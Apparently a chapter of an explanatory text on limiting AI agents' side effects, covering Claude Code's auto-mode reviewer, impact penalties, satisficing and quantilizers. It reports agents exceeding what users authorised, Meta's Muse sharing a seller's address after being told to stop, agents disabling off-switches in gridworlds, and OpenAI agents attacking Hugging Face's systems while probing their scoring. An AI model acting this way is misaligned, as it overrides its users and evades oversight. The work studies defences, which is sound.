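In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer blocks actions itself. The coding agent used to ask for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans.

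According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that can't change anything run without review, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer unless one of the user's own rules already allows or blocks them.

The reviewer is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because these may contain prompt injections. The reviewer first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it looks at the same information again and reasons step by step before it decides.

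The reviewer is instructed to judge a command by what it would do, even if the wording looks harmless. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer must evaluate the script's contents. It must also decide whether the user authorized the command's effect. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. If the agent then tries to delete branches on the shared server, the reviewer should block it because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

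When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and involve the user.

Hiding the results of tool calls from the reviewer makes some predictions harder. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a specific job number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic later gave the reviewer selected facts about the system. The reviewer now receives a list of unsaved changes to the code before a command that could discard them. Before the agent uploads code, the reviewer checks whether the destination is public. A similar reviewer in the shop would need the customer's refund count.

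Anthropic measured the reviewer's mistakes on actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent tried something dangerous that the user had not authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be considerably higher or lower. The 52 cases include only actions that an employee denied or that somebody flagged later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

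In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer might treat the request as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The reviewer's predictions were mostly good in these cases.

### Comparing the reviewer with people

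For the August announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Testers rejected only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have blocked 943. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

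Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and the commands were designed to be clearly dangerous. The reviewer's 11% miss rate here therefore can't replace the 17% from real cases, where it was often hard to tell what the user had meant.

When every action needed their approval, Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach, far more than these testers did. They read plain-language descriptions instead of commands and had only 18 decisions to make. The tasks and people also differed, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of clearer prompts, but it suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

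Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is weak evidence about the reviewer, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it.

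In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Zimo Ji, Zongjie Li and colleagues independently tested the reviewer's main weakness by giving Claude Code's auto mode a set of deliberately ambiguous requests called AmPermBench. According to Yan, the results showed that automated permission systems missed some cases in which the agent exceeded its permissions. Because the requests were chosen to be difficult, the test doesn't show how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. But it supports Anthropic's own finding that the reviewer has trouble deciding what a vague request authorizes.

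Some of Anthropic's customers limit what the reviewer may decide. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, keep outright bans on the most dangerous commands. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

### The Muse keyboard sale

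In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, found that he had allowed more than he intended when he let Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, send messages. He had listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for 15 Canadian dollars. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes the screenshots he posted. A buyer arranged through the chat to collect the keyboard that evening and arrived at Robb's building at about 9:15, but Robb knew nothing about it. At 9:27 the buyer received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!" The buyer left without the keyboard at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

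Robb at first objected that he had never approved the arrangement. He then went through the records with Meta's staff, according to SMARTmania's Czech report, *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. When Muse had asked for permission to message buyers, he could approve once or permanently, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The message template included the pickup address he had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to ask him before accepting an offer.

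Robb had approved the action of sending messages to buyers. In those messages, Muse gave a stranger Robb's address, agreed on a price, arranged a visit and claimed that Robb was at home. Someone who hands over a Marketplace inbox might foresee some of these consequences, but the permission didn't list them or let Robb accept some and refuse others. Yan's category of "sending or publishing information" would have had the same problem, because an "allow" rule would have covered all of these messages.

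Meta found no breach of its privacy controls and, according to Mint, promised to make the permission prompt clearer. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that purchases need the user's approval every time, but users can give lasting permission for other tasks. Robb was selling, so a rule about purchases would not have stopped Muse from accepting the offer. A prompt requesting permission to give out his address and invite buyers to his home would have described the consequences he cared about.

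According to Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, a Cypriot newspaper column based on the Guardian's reporting, Muse later told Robb that it had wrongly combined two approvals, one for using his address as the pickup point and one for automatic replies. An agent's account of its own mistake isn't strong evidence of what caused it, though this one fits the records. The column also reports that Robb then told Muse to stop sharing his address and asked some friends to test whether it would comply, but Muse gave the address to five more people. A data-flow rule that withheld the address until Robb approved a particular buyer would not have depended on Muse following his instruction.

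## Penalties for side effects in the agent's objective

Shields, reviewers and permission prompts deal with actions that an agent has already proposed. An *impact measure* influences which action the agent chooses, because it scores the agent's side effects and the designer subtracts that score from the agent's reward. This limits effects through the agent's objective, without a list of forbidden effects. Researchers have developed the method mainly for reinforcement learning agents in small simulated worlds.

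Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the task reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ, and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the next state. The *baseline*, *s*′ₜ₊₁, is the state the designer compares *s*ₜ₊₁ with. The *deviation*, *d*, measures how much the two states differ, and β is the weight given to that difference.

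A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A rule against irreversible changes would stop an agent from making an omelette, because it has to break eggs. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, but saving a few seconds by knocking over a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. The agent may still pursue its task as hard as it can, as long as the gains exceed the penalties.

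### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a simulated grid of squares, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the sushi. With a starting-state baseline and either of the two main deviation measures, the agent took the dish off the belt, because an eaten dish would have counted as a change. Researchers call this behavior *interference*. In the shop, every new order changes the database, so an agent with this baseline would have a reason to cancel customers' orders.

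The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the person from eating the sushi, because the person would have eaten it anyway. But the baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the result it was supposed to achieve. In another gridworld, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. An agent with no penalty almost always left the vase safe, so the penalty caused the damage here. The shop's agent could likewise refund £40, collect its reward, and then charge the customer £40 so that the accounts look as if it had never issued the refund.

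The *stepwise inaction baseline* removes this incentive. It compares acting now with doing nothing now, given everything the agent has already done. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

This comparison can miss delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. To include delayed effects, the designer can simulate both worlds further into the future, with the agent doing nothing more in either. These simulations are called *inaction rollouts*. If a refund causes an account to be flagged today and closed tomorrow, the rollout has to run for at least two days to include the closure.

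### Relative reachability

An obvious way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But this measure reaches its maximum at the first irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase could break a hundred more with no further penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

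*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum covers every state *x* in *S*, the set of possible states, and |*S*| is the number of states in it. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach *x* from *s* and 0 if it can't. Other versions give lower values to states that take longer to reach.

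Suppose a room contains two vases, and all that matters is which are intact. There are four possible states: both, only the left, only the right, or neither. From the baseline, with both intact, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks the left vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, so the penalty is 3/4, or 0.75. Moving a vase to another table adds no penalty in this version, because the agent can move it back.

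### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The agent isn't supposed to pursue these goals. The designer uses them to measure how much an action changes what the agent could achieve. In the later version of the formula, the agent's reward is

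*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*N*) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for the task, *N* is the number of auxiliary goals and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and pursued that goal from then on. The weight λ has the same role as β. The 2019 version divides the sum by the total value of the auxiliary goals after inaction instead of by *N*.

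Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and its two auxiliary goals are cleaning the windows and arranging flowers in a vase. If the robot does nothing, these goals are worth 5 and 3. If it takes a short route and breaks the vase, they are worth 5 and 0. With λ = 1, the penalty for the short route is

(1/2) × (|5 − 5| + |0 − 3|) = 1.5.

A detour would leave both values unchanged but reduce the task reward by 1. The robot therefore takes the detour. With λ = 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.75, which is less than the reward lost by taking the detour, so the robot breaks the vase. The choice changes at λ = 2/3, but the designer has to set λ without knowing that there will be a vase in the way.

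AUP penalizes increases in the auxiliary values as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent about to be switched off. If it does nothing, it will be unable to achieve any goal, so disabling the switch raises all its auxiliary values. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage the agent from doing so. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on increases can also discourage improvements that people want.

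### Tests in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five gridworlds. Each gridworld had a task for the agent to complete and a particular problem it could cause: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

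| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline with rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, learned without a model of the world | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
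| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalty on decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because its comparison covered only one step, and the shutdown came later. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and also penalized increases. The results in the table therefore reflect those two choices more than the difference between states and goals.

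Each auxiliary goal assigned a random reward to every state. The researchers normally used 30 of these goals, but five were enough to protect the crate. Their explanation is that many goals depend on the same things, so an action that makes one goal harder often makes others harder too. If so, the designer can protect a goal without writing it down.

The tests also showed that a penalty can stop an agent from doing useful work. Reaching the goal square ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so the scaled penalty for finishing was λ. The reward for finishing was 1. The net reward was therefore 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

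### SafeLife

Gridworlds with a few dozen states cannot show whether the method works in a complicated environment. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which are worth no points. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

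Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. They tested each agent on 100 levels, ten times per level. On levels where nothing moved by itself, a penalty weight of 1 reduced damage to green patterns from 35% to 21% of the possible maximum, but it also reduced the agent's score for building patterns from 48% to 42% of the maximum.

The same penalty did badly where the board changed by itself. Some levels contained spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. In the removal task on these levels, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new cells to keep the board as it had been. This is the sushi problem on a larger scale. When the agent only had to reach an exit, a weight of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without making the agent any safer.

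Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to predict how much of this reward it could obtain, and the final 3.9 million training on the task with the penalty. Two of the tasks had slightly different schedules.

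The table compares AUP with the same training algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Task reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 27.8% of the unpenalized level |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% of the unpenalized level | 39% |

The starting-state penalty often protected green cells better than AUP on the three tasks without spawners, but usually earned less reward. Near spawners, it usually earned no reward. AUP's advantage was that it kept working when the world changed for reasons other than the agent's actions.

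In the main comparison, the researchers tested each agent only on the eight levels it had trained on. When they trained agents on more levels, side effects tended to increase, although AUP agents still caused fewer than the unpenalized agent. Adding auxiliary goals had helped in the gridworlds but did not help here, which surprised the researchers. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving. Because AUP shapes what an agent learns, the agent can still cause serious damage while it is learning.

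### Work on language-model agents

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly measured the side effects of language-model agents in evaluations and have done little to penalize those effects. The paper focuses on training instead, but none of its trained agents learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluated 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent took an unauthorized action with a side effect, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% on the others. The rate also varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed similar numbers of tasks, so a designer cannot infer an agent's side effects from its success rate.

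One recent method does apply an AUP-style penalty to language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, leave the model's training alone and apply the penalty when the system chooses an action. The main model proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. Other models, called overseers, also score them. The system then picks the action *a* with the highest value of

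*U*(*s*, *a*) − λₜ Σ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|.

*U* is the main model's score, *q*ᵢ is the score from overseer *i*, and *a*₀ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The overseers' scores replace AUP's auxiliary values, which nobody knows how to compute for most real tasks.

The system also adjusts λ as it works:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed after the latest action, α is the rate of harm the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, an action with a harm of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01, so nine harmless actions cancel out one harmful action, which corresponds to the 10% target. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average harm is at most α, provided the default action is harmless and the overseers always score it differently from the alternatives.

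One test of the method used text adventure games in which players can gain points by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each checked for one kind of problem. In one game, the rate of avoidable ethical violations was 21.5% without a penalty and 10.9% with a 10% target, while the average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. Always choosing the default eliminated the violations but reduced the reward to 35.0. In an experiment with a coding agent, the method also kept harmful choices close to the target rate, though the agent solved fewer problems.

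Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the guarantee is a poor fit for rare disasters because it concerns an average. Somebody also has to find out how much harm each action did. In the games, another language model judged this immediately, but in the shop, an account closure might go unnoticed until the customer complained.

### Disagreements about what counts as doing nothing

The stepwise baseline prevents an agent from undoing its task, but it also removes the incentive to reverse its side effects. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty.

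One proposed fix is to return to the inaction baseline, which rewards cleaning up, and to keep rewarding the agent while its task remains complete. The agent would then lose reward if it put the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks are never complete, and an agent that keeps earning reward has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram to separate the steps towards a goal from the goal's consequences. The agent could close the door, because opening it was only a step, but could not take back the customer's £40, which is a consequence of settling the complaint. They don't yet know how to do this for tasks without a distinct goal state.

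Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, inaction at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent whose effects are measured against inaction would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. A designer could use a safer default, such as following the road, but would need to find one for every task. Inaction can cause harm in the shop too, because a customer whose complaint goes unanswered may ask the bank to reverse the payment.

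In a chaotic environment, even small actions can make the future very different from the baseline. A large penalty weight λ then stops the agent from acting at all, while a small one fails to prevent serious damage. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures, so that random differences would largely cancel out. They knew of no working version of this method in 2021.

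Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. But the range of values that are both safe and useful may be narrow, and a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps can miss it. In the robot and vase example, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 in one step is enough to make the robot break the vase. Overman and Bayati's automatic adjustment avoids this guesswork, but it works by letting some harm happen and reacting to it.

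### Effects the measure leaves out

AUP penalizes an effect only if it changes the value of an auxiliary goal. If the robot's designer had included only the goal of cleaning windows, breaking the vase would carry no penalty at any λ. Adding irrelevant goals can also weaken the protection. If the designer adds eight goals that don't involve the vase to the original two, the penalty at λ = 1 falls from 1.5 to 0.3, and the robot takes the short route.

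A measure can also count the wrong thing. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless gas. The designer could give toxic waste a higher weight, but an impact measure was meant to make listing such things unnecessary.

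Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review an earlier proposal to track billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of a stock exchange. Somebody would still have to choose the features. Naiff and Goel suggest training a model on people's ratings of how much impact an action has, since people may agree on which changes are big even when they disagree on whether those changes are good. They warn that an agent might learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask its designer for guidance instead of just discouraging the action.

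The agent also has to predict an effect before the penalty for it can influence its choice. If the shop agent's model of the billing software omits the anti-fraud rule, the account closure adds nothing to the penalty for the fifth refund, however large λ is. Naiff and Goel found little research on how errors in an agent's model of the world affect impact measures.

AUP has another gap because it measures what the agent itself can achieve. An agent could create a second agent, or persuade a person, to take an action it would be penalized for taking itself. Its own abilities might hardly change, so the penalty would be small. A measure based on features of the world would avoid this problem, because it would count a closed account the same whoever closed it.

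### Why companies that rent a model can rarely use these penalties

Most of these methods require access to the agent's training. A company that rents a language model sends it text and receives text or tool calls. The provider has already trained the model, so the company has no reward to subtract a penalty from. It can write "avoid side effects" in the instructions, but the model has to interpret the phrase, and no formula measures the result.

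Even if the provider allowed further training, the shop would need a simulation, because the SafeLife agents practised for millions of steps and the shop could not let an agent practise on real customers. Such a simulation would be as hard to build as the complete model that a shield requires. The gridworld experiments also used perfect simulators to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. Exact relative reachability would be impractical to calculate because it compares every pair of states, and 1,000 orders, each either refunded or not, have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

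The provider could train a model with such penalties in many simulated workplaces, and the model might learn to be cautious in general. But the provider doesn't know that this shop closes accounts after five refunds.

Overman and Bayati's method is the most practical of these for a business like the shop, because it works without retraining. The shop could ask the model for several ways to settle a complaint, such as a refund, a voucher or a replacement kettle, with referral to staff as the default. Smaller models could then act as overseers and score each option for different risks. This would be a control outside the agent, like the reviewer in Claude Code, and would leave the model's own objective unchanged. To catch the fifth refund, at least one overseer would need access to both the anti-fraud rule and the customer's refund count.

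## Bounded goals and limited optimization

An impact penalty depends on a measure of change, and every measure tried so far leaves something out. A designer can instead limit the agent's goal, or how hard the agent pursues it, in the hope that an agent with less to gain will do less damage. Whether this works depends on how the agent chooses among the many plans that would achieve the goal.

A *bounded goal* is one that a finite result achieves completely. "Refund order 1182" is bounded because a second refund adds nothing, but "Increase the shop's sales" is unbounded because the shop could always sell more.

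To describe how an agent chooses, let *U* be a number that scores how well an outcome meets the goal, and let E[*U* | *p*] be the average score to expect from plan *p*. A *maximizer* picks the plan with the highest E[*U* | *p*]. A *satisficer* accepts any plan with

E[*U* | *p*] ≥ *t*,

where *t* is a threshold the designer sets.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) uses the term *mild optimization* for the broader aim of building systems that stop once they have achieved a goal well enough. In one example, people ask an advanced system for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. They might approve of a plan to rent computers and search for a remedy, and object to a plan to cover the planet with robotic laboratories that searched faster but damaged the biosphere. Both plans pursue the same goal, and the second may well score higher.

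### A fixed number of paperclips

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a bounded goal is not enough to make a maximizer stop when it has finished. His example is an AI that has to make a million paperclips. Suppose *U* is 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. The expected value of *U* is then the probability that the AI has succeeded.

An AI whose goal is to make one million paperclips can't be certain it has finished, because it may have miscounted or a sensor may be faulty. If it is 99% sure, counting again can raise the probability to 99.9%. A maximizer will count again, because it prefers any increase in probability and the goal gives no weight to the time and resources that counting takes. It can then build better sensors to reach 99.99%, and more computers to look for errors in its own reasoning. The AI therefore always has a use for more resources, even though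 its goal is finite.

The argument assumes that the AI can never be completely certain it has achieved its goal, that the goal does not penalize using resources, and that the AI can obtain more of them. The shop's agent meets the first two assumptions if its only goal is to make sure that a customer has received £40. It might query the billing service repeatedly, then email the customer every hour to ask whether the money has arrived. This would be a nuisance, but the agent would soon run out of ways to become more certain. Bostrom was concerned with machines capable enough to keep finding new ways.

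### Plans that are good enough

A satisficer avoids this particular trap. With a threshold of 0.95, the AI can stop at 0.99 without a recount.

But the threshold applies only to the probability of success, so many plans may meet it. Running one factory for a week might succeed with probability 0.97, and seizing every factory in the region with probability 0.9999. If both meet the threshold, a satisficer has no reason to choose one over the other. Similarly, if the shop's agent must settle a complaint with at least 95% probability, it could meet that requirement by refunding the kettle or by refunding everything the customer has ever bought.

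A satisficing agent's choice depends on which acceptable plan it finds first. Bostrom pointed out that an AI might search for plans differently from people. "Do whatever makes success most likely" is a short plan and easy to recognize as good enough, so a satisficer could adopt it at once and behave like a maximizer. People tend to assume the agent will find an ordinary plan first because ordinary plans come to their own minds first.

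A satisficer might also build a maximizer and hand the task to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, discusses this objection in *New paper* (2015). Today's agents may be safe in practice because they rarely think of such plans. Taylor and colleagues do not accept this as a long-term solution, because it would fail as soon as a more capable system thought of such a plan.

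### Domesticity

Bostrom's own proposal was domesticity, in which the AI's goals also limit what it tries to interfere with. His main example is an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle whose only goal was to answer as accurately as possible could have a reason to turn ever more of its surroundings into computers to check its answers, or to arrange for people to ask it easier questions. A domestic oracle would instead aim to give an answer while otherwise affecting the world as little as possible.

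The last part of that goal is the difficult part. Naiff and Goel illustrate this with a problem from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, "and do nothing else". Making the strawberries is a bounded goal, though far beyond present technology. But the AI can't literally do nothing else, since any machine that makes strawberries also uses electricity and warms the air. The designer therefore has to specify which other changes matter, and impact penalties have the same problem.

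The shop could give its agent a domestic goal by telling it to settle the open complaint and affect only that order and that customer's balance. This would rule out the agent's survey of kettle sales, at least if the shop counts reading other people's orders as affecting something. It would prevent the account closure only if the agent knew about the anti-fraud rule.

### Costs, deadlines and narrow tasks

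One reply to the paperclip argument is to include the cost of resources in the goal. Suppose a finished batch is worth $1,000 and the AI's score falls by 1 for every dollar it spends:

*U* = 1,000 × (1 if the batch is complete, otherwise 0) − dollars spent.

Raising the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999 now adds 0.009 × $1,000, or $9, to the expected score, so the AI will pay for a $5 recount but not a $20 sensor. Raising it again to 0.9999 adds only 90 cents, so even a maximizer soon has a reason to stop trying to increase it.

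This works only for losses that the designer has included in the goal. If the goal counts the company's money but not other people's, an AI that can use a neighbour's factory without paying can become more certain without any penalty. To include every loss, the designer would again have to list every side effect.

A deadline removes a different reason to acquire resources. If only the paperclips that exist at midnight on Friday count, the AI gains nothing from a factory that opens on Saturday. But an agent can still do lasting damage before the deadline. The shop's agent, for example, could issue forty refunds in a minute. A goal that ends on Friday also gives the agent no reason to avoid harm that appears on Saturday.

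A third reply is to give AI systems only narrow tasks. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very capable AI from many separate services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. On this view, optimization can even help with safety, because a service optimized to do one job using few resources will leave out wasteful steps. Drexler's proposal is a way to organize AI development, but it doesn't prevent someone from building an agent with broader aims.

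A narrow assignment can also have wide effects. OpenAI had given its agents security exercises, many of them impossible, in which each agent had to find a hidden answer. In July 2026, about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies attempts to look up solutions as a main cause. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, instead concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the correct answer but believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it.

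These agents' persistence resembles the endless recount, although they were not simple maximizers of the kind Bostrom described. They continued because they doubted that a finite task was complete, and nothing they gained could have improved their scores. Their assignment was narrow, but it set no point at which they should accept failure.

### How a quantilizer chooses

The replies above change the agent's goal. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, proposed in a paper MIRI published in 2015, instead changes how the agent chooses its actions. It needs a source of ordinary behaviour, such as a record of what competent people do in the same situation. The agent ranks the possible actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random.

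Suppose a company has an agent that orders supplies, and records of its purchasing staff's work define ordinary behaviour. For each kind of order, the records show 100 equally common ways to handle it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 scores all 100 and chooses uniformly at random from the best five. With *q* = 1, it would imitate the staff. With *q* close to 0, it would always choose the highest-scoring of the 100.

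Quantilization gives the agent some of the benefit of optimization without letting it search for extreme solutions. MIRI gives the example of an AI meant to reduce cancer deaths. Its badly written goal might give a high score to causing some other fatal disease, since its victims can't die of cancer. A maximizer could choose this plan, but a quantilizer will almost never choose it if the trusted distribution gives it a very low probability.

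The same reasoning applies to handing the task over to another agent. Building a maximizer may be an excellent way to satisfice, but a quantilizer is unlikely to build one unless people in the record often do.

### The quantilizer bound

Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the trusted source takes action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction *q* and divides the remaining probabilities by *q* so that they again add up to 1. If an action falls on the boundary, it receives whatever probability is left. No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

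*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the cost of any side effect, with *c*(*a*) ≥ 0. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the trusted source's expected cost. If the staff cause an average of $2 of unintended damage per order, an agent with *q* = 0.05 causes an average of at most $2/0.05 = $40 per order.

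The agent can reach this limit. Suppose 99 of the 100 ways to handle an order do no damage and one does $200 of damage, for an average of $2. If the harmful one scores among the top five, the quantilizer chooses it a fifth of the time, for an expected cost of $40 per order. A maximizer might choose it every time and cost the company $200 per order.

The designer doesn't have to know what *c* measures. The same inequality covers lost money, deleted files, closed accounts and effects that nobody has thought of, as long as the trusted source rarely causes them. The quantilizer restricts the choice of actions, which bounds their effects, but its goal can still be badly wrong. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that no other strategy achieves the goal better while keeping every possible cost within the same factor.

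A company could get a similar bound by drawing 20 options from the trusted source and taking the one with the highest score. The chance that a particular action is among the 20 is at most 20 times its usual probability, so the factor is again 20. If a language model supplied the options, however, the bound would be relative to the damage that the model's choices usually do, rather than the staff's.

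### Several steps

The bound becomes much weaker when the agent makes a series of choices and the damage depends on their combination. For example, an accident might require three unusual decisions in a row, each of which the staff make once in 100 cases. If the decisions are independent, the staff cause the accident once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 can make each decision up to 20 times as likely, or once in five cases. It may then cause the accident once in 125 attempts, 8,000 (20³) times as often as the staff. An expected cost of $2 for the whole sequence could rise to $16,000.

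To avoid this, the agent can apply the rule once to the whole three-step plan, which keeps the factor at 20. It then needs a record of complete plans, including how people respond to what happens along the way. Alternatively, it can use a larger *q* at each step. Choosing from the top 37% three times gives a factor of just under 20, but makes the agent only slightly more selective than the staff.

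MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. An agent that answers complaints all day is in a repeated game, because each answer can change what customers do next.

### What the bound takes for granted

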